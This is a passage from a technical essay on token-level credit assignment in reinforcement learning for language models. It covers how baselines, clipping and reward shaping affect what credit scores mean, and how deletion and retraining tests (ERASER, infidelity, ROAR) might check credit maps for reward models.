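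An explanation that works for one target may not work for others. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, explain a learned reward by showing two short action sequences that start from the same situation, with the average reward for each. They judge these explanations by whether a neural network trained on them can predict the rewards of new sequences. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation shows what the reward depends on, but an explanation could pass it and still be useless for predicting what a policy trained on that reward would do.

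### The push on a sampled token

Credit has little effect on a token that the policy was almost certain to write, and a short derivation shows how little. The policy computes a raw score $z_b$, called a logit, for every possible next token $b$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the log-probability of the sampled token $a$ is

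$$\log \pi(a) = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_a$ is 1. The derivative of the logarithm is $e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$, which is the token's own probability $p$. With credit $c$, the push on the sampled token's logit is therefore

$$c \, \frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_a} = c\,(1-p),$$

multiplied by the learning rate. Every other token $b$ gets a push of $-c\,\pi(b)$ on its logit, so the pushes at one position add up to zero.

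A credit of 4 on a token with probability 0.99 gives a push of 0.04, while a credit of 0.5 on a token with probability 0.3 gives a push of 0.35. On a map of credit scores, the near-certain token looks eight times as important as the other, but its logit moves only about a ninth as far. The gap in probability changes is even wider. If there is only one alternative token, a small step of size $\eta$ changes $p$ by about $2\eta c\,p(1-p)^2$, which is $0.0008\eta$ for the near-certain token and $0.147\eta$ for the other.

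The same factor reappears deeper in the network. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that the size of one token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $|c|(1-p)$, as long as no layer stretches or shrinks its input without limit. In their measurements on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced, on their own, a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient. Tokens above 0.8 produced one half as long. (A part can be longer than the whole because the terms point in different directions and partly cancel.)

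We could correct a credit map for this by multiplying each score by $1-p$. The corrected map would describe the push on each logit fairly well if logits could move independently, but every position uses the same parameters. An update that makes one token more likely therefore also shifts the logits at every other position.

To measure how much this matters, Yang and colleagues took single training steps on logic puzzles and looked at tokens with positive advantages, which the update is supposed to make more likely. Slightly fewer than half of those with a probability above 0.75 became more likely. They also found that the probabilities of high-probability tokens changed more in a step that used only tokens with a probability below 0.25 than in a step that used only the high-probability tokens.

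So for these tokens, positive credit predicted the direction of change no better than chance. The experiment covered only one model and ten batches, with plain gradient descent, and the near-certain tokens had little room to become more likely. Still, the result contradicts the most natural reading of a credit map, which is that the policy will write positively coloured tokens more often.

### Different credit, the same expected update

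Even for the parameter push alone, credit scores are less informative than they look, because very different scores can produce the same update on average. Take any number $b(s)$ that depends only on the prefix $s$, meaning the prompt and the tokens so far. Subtract it from the credit of whichever token the policy samples next. The average effect on the update is minus

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

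GRPO uses one group average for the whole prompt, but the argument works separately at each prefix, so we can choose a different baseline for every position. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, state the general condition that a baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action, but not on the action itself.

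Suppose two tokens in a rollout have credits of 0.6 and 0.2. If we subtract a baseline of 0.5 at the prefix before the first token and 0 at the prefix before the second, the credits become 0.1 and 0.2. The first token looked three times as important as the second and now looks half as important, but the expected update hasn't changed.

Subtracting 0.5 from both credits at the first position doesn't change the average push on a token's logit. Suppose the policy chooses there between two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and their credits are 0.6 and 0.4. The first token's logit gets a push of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 when the policy samples that token and −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 when it samples the other, which averages 0.05. After the subtraction, the credits are 0.1 and −0.1, and the push is 0.05 in both cases. On average, only the difference in credit between candidates at the same prefix affects the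 update. A credit map shows only the token that the policy sampled at each prefix, so readers can compare it only with tokens at other prefixes.

Schulman and colleagues list six kinds of weight that all give the same expected policy gradient. We can apply three of them to rollout 1. Assume that the policy starts with a 5/9 chance of success and that the choice between "60" and "50" is the only one that affects it:

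| Weight on each token | "We" | "60" | "180" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the whole rollout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of success after writing the token | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the chance of success | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |

A reader would draw three different conclusions from these maps about what mattered, yet on average the maps train the policy identically. If the target is value change, only the last row is right, and *OPPO* (2026) uses that row as its ideal. The changes in value along a rollout add up to the reward minus the initial chance of success, here 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, so credit assignment means dividing this total correctly. A correct division reduces noise, and Schulman and colleagues say that using value change as the weight gives almost the lowest possible variance. But we can't infer from a policy's average improvement that its credit scores were those in the last row.

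The same problem affects rewards placed on individual tokens. Potential-based shaping is a standard way to add such rewards without changing the task. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the prefix, called a potential, and adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward for each token. If the trainer weights a token by the sum of all rewards from there on, without discounting, nearly everything cancels. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. With $\Phi = 0$ at the end of the response, what remains is

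$$\sum_{k \ge t} \big[r_k + \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is the original weight minus a number that depends only on the prefix, so potential-based shaping is just another baseline.

Li and colleagues prove this invariance for token rewards in language models, to show that redistributing reward does not harm training. But the invariance is a problem for anyone reading the rewards as an explanation. The sum of RED's rewards from any token onwards equals the full response's score minus the score of the prefix before that token. If we replaced every intermediate score with an arbitrary number that depends only on the prefix, the expected update would stay the same. In the Disney example, this could move the largest reward from "Yes" to a comma. The scores may still describe the reward model accurately, but successful training with them is not evidence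 that they do.

Some scores leave the baseline undetermined from the start. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on preferences and uses its raw output for each token as credit. The paper shows that, for the best possible model, this output matches the token's expected future reward only after we subtract from each quantity its average over the possible next tokens. We can therefore compare candidate tokens at the same position, but we need to know the averages to compare tokens at different positions, which is the only comparison a coloured map of one response offers.

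### Where the equivalence fails

The argument is about averages over many rollouts, but any actual update uses a finite batch. Two tokens with credits of +1 and −1 have a total credit of zero, but each credit multiplies a different gradient vector, so the terms don't cancel. Singh and colleagues point out that shaping can move a sampled update in directions that no reweighting of whole responses could produce. So for a particular step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, whether the credits were 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.1 and 0.2 affects the new parameters, even though the difference is sampling noise.

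Clipping breaks the equivalence even on average, because the proof assumes that every token's term counts, and with clipping the baseline can change which terms do. Trainers often take several steps on one batch, so after the first step the policy no longer matches the one that generated the rollouts. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time. They drop a token's term if its credit is positive and $\rho$ is above $1+\varepsilon$, or if its credit is negative and $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, they drop the term for a token whose ratio is 1.3 and whose credit is 0.2. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 changes the credit to −0.3, so they keep the term, with a weight of −0.3 × 1.3 = −0.39.

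Data from an older policy cause a related problem. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that a baseline stays neutral if each response's term is multiplied by its full probability ratio, the current policy's probability divided by that of the policy that generated the response. Full ratios can be enormous for long responses, so many methods cap them, and the choice of baseline then affects what the policy learns. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a negative baseline discourages the policy from raising a response's probability far above what it was when the data were generated, while a positive one makes the policy more deterministic.

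(GRPO's own baseline also breaks the rule slightly, because the group average includes the rollout's own reward. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the harm is trivial. The result equals the reward minus the average of the *other* rollouts, multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which is 3/4 for a group of four.)

The most important failure for the methods in the previous section comes from using credit directly as a loss weight. If the trainer sums token rewards, the arbitrary potentials cancel. If it multiplies each token's gradient by $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ alone, they don't, because $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ depends on which token the policy sampled. Potentials from a faulty scorer will then teach the policy faulty preferences. Schulman and colleagues similarly note that, with value estimates, the one-step difference gives an unbiased gradient only if the values are exactly right. Trainers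 that sum later rewards with an extra discount fall in between and are biased to the extent that the values are wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't cover methods that multiply the advantage by a relevance score. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* picks out the 40% of tokens that pass the most information towards the answer and increases their weight in the GRPO loss. Unlike subtracting a baseline, this multiplication can change the expected update as well as the noise.

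A potential that changes during training is a milder case. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a shaping reward based on a prediction of how much longer the response will be. The prediction depends on the current policy, so it must be updated as the policy learns. The paper acknowledges that the usual guarantee then no longer applies directly. The potential can stay fixed within a single training step, so the cancellation still works there, but the reward being maximised is no longer guaranteed to stay the same from one step to the next.

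Any claim about credit therefore depends on the details of the trainer. With undiscounted sums, fresh rollouts and no clipping, the expected update is not evidence for one baseline over another. But if the trainer uses direct weights or clipped ratios, different scores train different policies, so we can use training results to distinguish some of them.

### A wrong reward that trained good policies

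Reward dependence and behaviour change are at opposite ends of the chain, and an experiment on small video games shows that they can differ widely. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) applied saliency methods to learned rewards and then trained policies on the same rewards.

Michaud and colleagues' clearest case is CoinFlipGoal, a gridworld shown as an 11-by-11 image, in which an agent has to reach a goal block that appears at random in the top left or bottom right. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from the images before and after each move by an expert policy. Computing the true reward requires both images, because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, and only the earlier image shows where the goal was.

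A simple gradient map showed that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the later image, so it couldn't be using the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 otherwise.

They then built inputs to check the guess. When they removed the goal from the grid, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0, although the agent had just reached the first. With many goals, it was a large negative number. This is about as good as a saliency explanation of reward dependence gets, because the map suggested a specific hypothesis and the handmade inputs could have refuted it but didn't.

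A policy trained on an inaccurate learned reward can still perform well. Michaud and colleagues trained policies on learned rewards in CoinFlipGoal and in a second environment, TwoGoals, which has a goal in each corner. In both, the policy got almost the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The learned reward in TwoGoals was badly off, at about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 when it didn't, but the policy could still learn from it because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one.

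A saliency method treats every change in the output as equally important, but only some changes affect the policy. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive constant changes every output but leaves the best policy unchanged. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs very little and still ruin the policy. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, which is why Michaud and colleagues cite it.

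The learned reward was still flawed, however. The paper describes an object that deletes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the true return would be zero. Whether the flaw affects behaviour depends on what the environment allows the policy to do, which a saliency map of the reward network doesn't show.

The results were worse on Atari. Policies trained on the learned reward scored 142 in Breakout and 712 in Seaquest, against 360 and 1,746 with the true reward. The saliency maps showed that the Seaquest network relied mainly on the on-screen score. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the network's output became much noisier, as expected from the maps. But the policy trained on this noisy reward scored 540, against 934 with the true reward. That is 58% of the true-reward score, compared with 41% when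 the display was there. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between those percentages, but it doesn't suggest that losing the most salient feature badly hurt the policy.

Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that a reward model that scored whole responses could be more accurate on test data than their token-level model, but the policies trained with the whole-response model were still worse.

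### Scoring tokens by the direction of the update

One way to narrow the gap is to make the credit account for the update. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DATC, which measures whether raising a sampled token's probability would also raise the reward.

DATC starts from the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to each token's embedding. The dot product of this gradient with the embedding of a candidate token $b$ gives a number $v(b)$, which estimates how much the reward model would like $b$ at that position. Next, DATC converts these estimates into a direction over the policy's logits:

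$$g_t(b) = \frac{p_t(b)}{\sigma}\Big(v_t(b) - \sum_c p_t(c)\,v_t(c)\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards. Raising the logits along $g_t$ should raise the reward fastest. The update, meanwhile, moves the logits along $k_t$, whose entries are $1-p$ for the sampled token and $-\pi(b)$ for each of the others, as derived above. DATC's score is the dot product

$$d_t = g_t \cdot k_t.$$

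It is positive if making the sampled token more likely should increase the reward and negative if it should decrease it.

With only two candidates, the score is $2p(1-p)^2\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is how much higher the reward model rates the sampled token than the alternative, divided by $\sigma$. If $\Delta$ is 1, the score is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and only 0.018 for one with probability 0.9. The reward model's preference is equally strong in both cases, but there is much less to gain from reinforcing a token that the policy already picks 90% of the time. P2T, which uses similar gradients of a reward model, doesn't account for the policy's alternatives, so it can't distinguish these cases.

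For training, DATC multiplies $d_t$ by the response's advantage $A$ and turns the results into positive weights with an average of 1. In the main experiments, most tokens get weights between 0.25 and 4, while line breaks, end markers and a few similar tokens keep a weight of 1. Training reinforces the tokens with the highest $d_t$ most strongly when the advantage is positive, and suppresses those with the lowest $d_t$ most strongly when it is negative. For example, one training response listed rainforest precipitation under "Tap water", and DATC penalized "water" heavily.

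The direction of the two vectors turned out to be essential to DATC. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, DATC won 49.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares responses with reference answers, and GRPO won 37.4%. Hu and colleagues then replaced the dot product with the product of the vectors' lengths, which measures how strongly the reward and the update react to a token but not whether they react in the same direction. The win rate fell to 1.5%, below the model's 7% before reinforcement learning.

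Hu and colleagues are also unusually careful about the assumption of independent logits, which they tested separately on 100 batches, each with eight responses to each of eight prompts. From the same starting parameters, they took one real optimiser step with DATC and one with GRPO. They then compared two estimates of DATC's advantage over GRPO for each batch. The first was predicted from the scores $d_t$, assuming that every logit moves on its own. The second was the actual difference between the two sets of new parameters, multiplied by the reward gradient. The rank correlation between the estimates was 0.62, and a linear fit explained about 35% of the variation. DATC had the advantage in all 100 batches.

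I read this as moderate support for DATC as an explanation of the parameter push. DATC gets the sign of the overall gain right but misses most of the variation in its size once shared parameters and the optimiser are included. The test compares whole batches, so it could hide large errors on individual tokens. It also doesn't measure behaviour, because the second number is estimated from the reward gradient at the old parameters, on the old responses. Nobody sampled new responses from the two policies to see which scored better.

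That last step can go badly wrong, because a direction that improves accuracy in a small update can reduce it when the policy moves too far. Singh and colleagues compared the update from their Monte Carlo credit with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. They looked only at the part of the update that no reweighting of whole responses could have produced. When they gave the credit a very high weight in training, the cosine between the two directions stayed at 0.97 or above throughout, where 1 means a perfect match, but accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. By the usual measure of divergence, the policy had moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in runs with a low weight, and its outputs had become much more random.

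### Is credit an explanation by construction?

Someone might object that credit doesn't need this testing because it is part of the loss. The trainer multiplied a token's gradient by 4 because the token's score was 4, and no experiment could show otherwise.

This is true, and it is an advantage over saliency maps, but a credit score gives only one factor in one term of a long sum. The size of that term also depends on $1-p$, and the final parameters depend on all the other terms too, which is how Yang and colleagues' positively credited tokens could become less likely.

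The score may not even be the final factor. Yang and colleagues write out the number that actually multiplies a token's gradient in their version of GRPO. The credit appears in it multiplied by the ratio $\rho$ and by a switch that is 0 whenever clipping applies. There is also a separate term from the penalty for moving away from the reference model,

$$\beta\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)} - 1\Big),$$

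which doesn't involve the credit at all. With $\beta = 0.03$, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 gets +0.03 from this term, even if its credit is zero. The optimiser then rescales the whole gradient, usually with a running record of gradients from earlier batches.

An engineer could log all of these quantities and reconstruct the update exactly. But this would work just as well if the scores were assigned to tokens at random, so reconstructing the update can't be what people mean when they say a token was rewarded for a reason.

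In *Let Credit Follow Computation*, Shi, Kang and Zhu (2026) divide training into evidence about success, a rule that carries this evidence to individual tokens, and an update rule that turns the result into new parameters. Credit is the output of the middle stage. The objection holds for part of what happens after that stage, but it doesn't address whether the evidence went to the right tokens. Their method uses the concentration of the policy's attention to decide how much of the later evidence to pass back across each token. It beat GRPO by 7.6 percentage points on held-out problems, but they say that this concentration "does not identify which token causally earned the reward".

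Checking the claim "the trainer gave this token a weight of 4" may only require reading the code. "This token earned the reward" is a claim about reward dependence or value change, and "the policy will now write this more often" is a claim about behaviour. Both of these could be false even if the token's weight was 4.

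## Deleting tokens and measuring the change in reward

The most direct test of a credit score is to delete the tokens with the highest credit from a finished response and score what remains. Researchers have tested saliency maps this way for years. If the reward falls, it depended on the deleted tokens. The test doesn't involve the policy, so it can't show how those tokens affected the update.

### Three deletion tests

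DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two deletion tests for text classifiers. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class on text $x$, and $r$ for the words that an explanation highlights. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when we delete the highlighted words, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those words, so (confusingly) a low value means that they were sufficient. When an explanation gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They do the same with random scores for comparison. Their results for film reviews were:

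| Source of the scores | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people and LIME did barely better than chance, but deleting the words LIME scored highest hurt the classifier most. Comparing each method with random scores is essential. On a fact-checking task, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, only slightly above the 0.034 for random scores.

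For a reward model $R$, a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a set $S$ of high-credit tokens, the same tests are

$$\text{Comp}(S) = R(x, y) - R(x, y_{\setminus S}), \qquad \text{Suff}(S) = R(x, y) - R(x, y_S),$$

where $y_{\setminus S}$ is the response without those tokens and $y_S$ is those tokens alone. Reward scores have no natural unit, so a fall of 0.8 means little until we compare it with the fall from deleting equally many random tokens. Credit can also be negative. Deleting the most negative tokens should raise the score, so the two ends of the ranking need separate tests.

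The deletion test should use the numbers that people will read. For example, P2T's influences might pass the test while its final rewards fail, because the rewards ignore each influence's sign.

With a pass/fail verifier, both measures can only be −1, 0 or 1 for any one deletion. One example is the rollout that ends "120 + 60 = 180", graded by a verifier that checks the last number. Deleting "180" leaves "60" as the last number, so the response fails and comprehensiveness is 1. Keeping only "180" still passes, so sufficiency is 0. Credit that goes entirely to "180" therefore gets a perfect result. VinePPO's credit, which is +0.44 for "60" and zero for "180", would fail this test, even though it may exactly match how each token changed the chance of success.

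Verifiers create other problems for the deletion test. In the rollout that ends in 170, no deletion produces 180, so every credit map gets the same result. If the response is a program and the verifier runs it, deleting almost any bracket makes the program fail, so nearly every token looks essential.

The third test checks the size of the scores as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity for an explanation $\Phi$ of a model $f$ as

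$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input. The first term is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and the bracket is the actual change. If the changes are deletions of random sets of tokens and $c_i$ is the credit of token $i$, this becomes

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S} c_i - [R(x, y) - R(x, y_{\setminus S})]\Big)^2\Big].$$

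Lower infidelity is better. Doubling every credit score leaves comprehensiveness and sufficiency unchanged but usually changes infidelity. This makes infidelity a poor fit for loss weights, which are no longer in units of reward. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a related criterion that uses the correlation between predicted and actual changes in reward, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter.

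The response "not moving" from the earlier comparison of credit methods shows how much depends on which deletions we choose. The reward model scored it −2, and the score was 3 without "not", −1 without "moving" and 0 without either. The actual changes are therefore −5, −1 and −2. The squared errors are:

| Credit for "not" and "moving" | Deleting one word (average) | Deleting both | All three deletions (average) |
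|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: −1.2, −0.8 | 7.24 | 0 | 4.83 |
| Shapley value: −3, +1 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 |
| Replacing one word by a blank: −5, −1 | 0 | 16 | 5.33 |
| Difference between prefixes: −1, −1 | 8 | 0 | 5.33 |

The only method that fails in the second column has a perfect result in the first. Deleting every token tests only whether the scores add up to the total, and it is easy to design a method that passes. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the insides of reward models, splits a reward among a model's components and checks that the parts sum to the reward. It still calls this attribution "purely observational", because a component's share can differ from how much the reward changes when someone alters that component.

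### Two tokens and one reward

Suppose a verifier passes any response that contains "180", and a response contains it twice. Deleting one copy leaves the other, so the reward doesn't change and single-token deletion gives both copies a credit of 0. The Shapley value averages each copy's contribution over the two orders in which the copies could be added. The first copy added raises the reward by 1 and the second adds 0, so each copy gets a credit of 0.5.

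Now suppose the verifier requires both the right number and a closing tag. Deleting either one loses the whole reward, so single-token deletion gives each a credit of 1. Shapley values average each token's contribution over both orders of adding them. In each order, the first token adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each token's Shapley value is again 0.5.

| | Either token is enough | Both tokens are needed |
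|---|---|---|
| Credit from deleting one token | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Difference between prefixes | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Fall in reward when we delete both | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in reward when we keep only one | 0 | 1 |

When two tokens determine a reward of 1, single-token deletion gives a total credit of 0 if either token is enough to earn the reward and 2 if both are needed. It also can't distinguish two copies of the answer from two irrelevant commas, since deleting any one of these leaves the reward unchanged. Shapley values always add up correctly, but they are the same whether either token is enough or both are needed, so a designer can't use them to tell whether removing a phrase would stop the reward.

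One number per token can't capture these combined effects. In the first case, deleting either token alone doesn't lower the reward, but deleting both lowers it by 1. Each token's credit would have to be 0, and the two credits would also have to add up to 1, which is impossible. Infidelity therefore can't reach zero on a test that includes all three deletions. High infidelity may mean that the credit is wrong, or only that the reward depends on combinations of tokens.

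Deleting tokens together would reveal the difference, but a 500-token response has 124,750 pairs to test. In practice, someone would have to delete whole phrases, or all the tokens that express the same thing, and would need some idea in advance of what that thing was.

### Unfamiliar text and the choice of placeholder

A verifier applies the same rule to any text, but a reward model is trained on finished, mostly fluent responses. Deleting a tenth of the tokens leaves broken sentences, which are rare in that training data. The score may then fall because the deleted words mattered, or because the text is unlike what the reward model was trained on. This problem is worse for sufficiency tests, since keeping only a tenth of a 500-token response leaves 50 scattered tokens.

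In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the first classifier's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged images were unfamiliar to it.

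Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found a related problem in text when they measured the sufficiency of words that people had highlighted, on several tasks and four small language models. On the same data, one model could be much more confident with the full text while another was more confident with the highlighted words alone. The paper concludes that sufficiency measures the effect of the surrounding context as much as the value of the highlighted words. A sufficiency score for credit would therefore be hard to interpret on its own, but it could still help to compare two credit methods on one reward model.

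Deleting a token usually means replacing it with something, and the choice of replacement also affects the result. P2T trained better policies with the padding token as its null token than with the end-of-turn marker. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* also tried two artificial vectors, the average of all token embeddings and a vector of zeros. Accuracy after training was 52.5% with the average and 51.4% with zeros, between the results for the two real tokens. The paper suggests that the artificial vectors did worse than padding because the process reward model had never been trained on such input. These results only measure performance after training, but they suggest that the reward without a given token differed noticeably across the four replacements.

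A placeholder can change how a model splits the rest of the text into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) masks letters in DNA sequences for a model that normally merges several letters into one token. Masking 300 of 512 letters increased the average input from 111.5 tokens to 445.9, so the deletion curve for this model reflects both the lost evidence and the change in tokens. Editing the token sequence directly would avoid this, but it can produce token combinations that never occur in normal text.

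The choice of placeholder doesn't always affect the result. In Kamp and colleagues' experiments, removing words and masking them gave similar sufficiency scores. It is sensible to run a deletion test with at least two placeholders and check whether the same credit method scores best with each.

*Soft* comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes, are meant to make the edits less drastic. They keep every token but set some entries of its embedding to zero. If a token has importance score $s$ between 0 and 1, each entry is kept with probability $s$ in the sufficiency test and $1 - s$ in the comprehensiveness test. This preserves the length and order of the text, but a partly zeroed embedding is still an artificial vector.

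The other remedy uses real words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, measure how much a prompt token matters by averaging over every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by how likely each is given the text on both sides. Applied to a reward model, the effect of token $i$ would be

$$R(x, y) - \sum_a p(a \mid \text{rest of the text})\, R(x, y_{i \leftarrow a}),$$

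where $y_{i \leftarrow a}$ is the response with token $a$ in position $i$. Likely replacements keep the text fluent, and no single placeholder decides the result. But each one needs its own reward-model call. The method also doesn't solve the redundancy problem, since the second "180" would still earn the reward.

### Testing credit with the edits that produced it

Several credit methods delete or mask tokens to compute their scores. Testing those scores with the same deletions gives them an unfair advantage.

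Yeh and colleagues prove this for infidelity. If the test deletes one feature at a time, scores computed the same way have the lowest possible infidelity. If the test instead draws sets of features with the probabilities that the Shapley formula implies, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity. In the "not moving" table, the blank-replacement method got a perfect 0 in the first column because the test repeated the calculation that had produced the scores.

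The same caution applies to LIME's good results in ERASER, since LIME's scores also come from masking words. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) repeats an earlier criticism that such tests treat the metric as the truth and measure how closely an explanation method resembles it. Koo and colleagues compute SHAP and LIME credit from masked responses, so a masking test would mostly show how well the simple linear model fits the changes in the reward model's score when tokens are masked.

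P2T uses a gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a token, and exact replacement would show how accurate the estimate is. SCAR approximates Shapley values by adding or removing whole groups of text together, and exact values on short responses would show how much error the grouping introduces. These are useful checks of the arithmetic, but they can't show whether replacing tokens with blanks is a sensible way to measure credit. Credit from masking needs to be tested with different edits, such as fluent rewrites or likely replacement words.

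Manna and Sett propose a test that doesn't use deletion. They make small changes to a text until the classifier changes its answer, then check whether the explanation changes too. A faithful explanation should change, because the model presumably reached the new answer differently. They call this only a necessary condition, and it is a weak one because random scores also change from one text to the next.

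### Retraining on the damaged data

Hooker and colleagues designed a remedy for unfamiliar inputs, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It works like this:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the saliency method under test.
2. Replace the top 10% in every image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on each version.
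4. Compare their accuracy with that of classifiers trained after random replacement.

The new classifiers have seen damaged images throughout training, so a fall in accuracy should mean that information has been lost. A small artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, shows the benefit of retraining. The test uses the worst possible ranking, which puts the informative features last. Accuracy soon drops without retraining, making the ranking look good, but with retraining it holds until 75% of the features are gone and the informative ones start to be removed.

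On real photographs, saliency maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random at finding the informative pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages many noisy copies of a map, did worse than a single map. Only two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging and one that uses their variance, clearly beat random ranking.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that ROAR's new classifier can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a saliency method always picks out the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the classifier can learn to recognize. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures new models, so it is better at showing which features matter in the dataset than which ones the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this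 change of model. They also say that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone, which is why they test several levels of removal.

The compute needed for retraining is another obstacle. Hooker and colleagues made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to cover eight methods at five levels with three repeats, and had to use small images instead of ImageNet. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used small images. In its results, accuracy held for three methods, including integrated gradients, until 70% of the pixels were gone.

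To adapt this test to reward models, we would compute the credit for each token in every preferred and rejected response in the human preference data, blank out the tokens with the most credit, and train a new reward model on the altered pairs. If those tokens were the ones that mattered, the new model would predict people's preferences less accurately than a model trained after random deletion. Testing four credit methods and a random control at five deletion levels, with three repeats each, would require training 75 reward models.

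The positions of the blanks could be an even bigger problem here than in images, because the original reward model determined them. If the blanks fall near the start of responses that model scored low and near the end of those it scored high, the new model could learn to predict the original scores from the positions of the blanks. Its accuracy would then stay high even if the credit was right.

The change of model also matters more. A policy trains against one particular reward model, including its flaws. If that model happened to reward flattery and the 75 new ones learned to ignore it, ROAR would judge credit on "What a great question" by the wrong standard. A cheaper compromise is to fine-tune one copy of the original on randomly blanked responses, check that it still agrees with the original on intact ones, and use it for all deletion tests. The copy is still a different model, but its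 agreement with the original is at least measurable. (With a verifier there is nothing to retrain.)

### Deletion tests on reward models so far

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to measure comprehensiveness, sufficiency or infidelity for the per-token credit of a reward model. This is surprising because comprehensiveness and sufficiency need only a few extra scores per response. Two studies come close, one by deleting much larger pieces of text and the other by editing behaviours.

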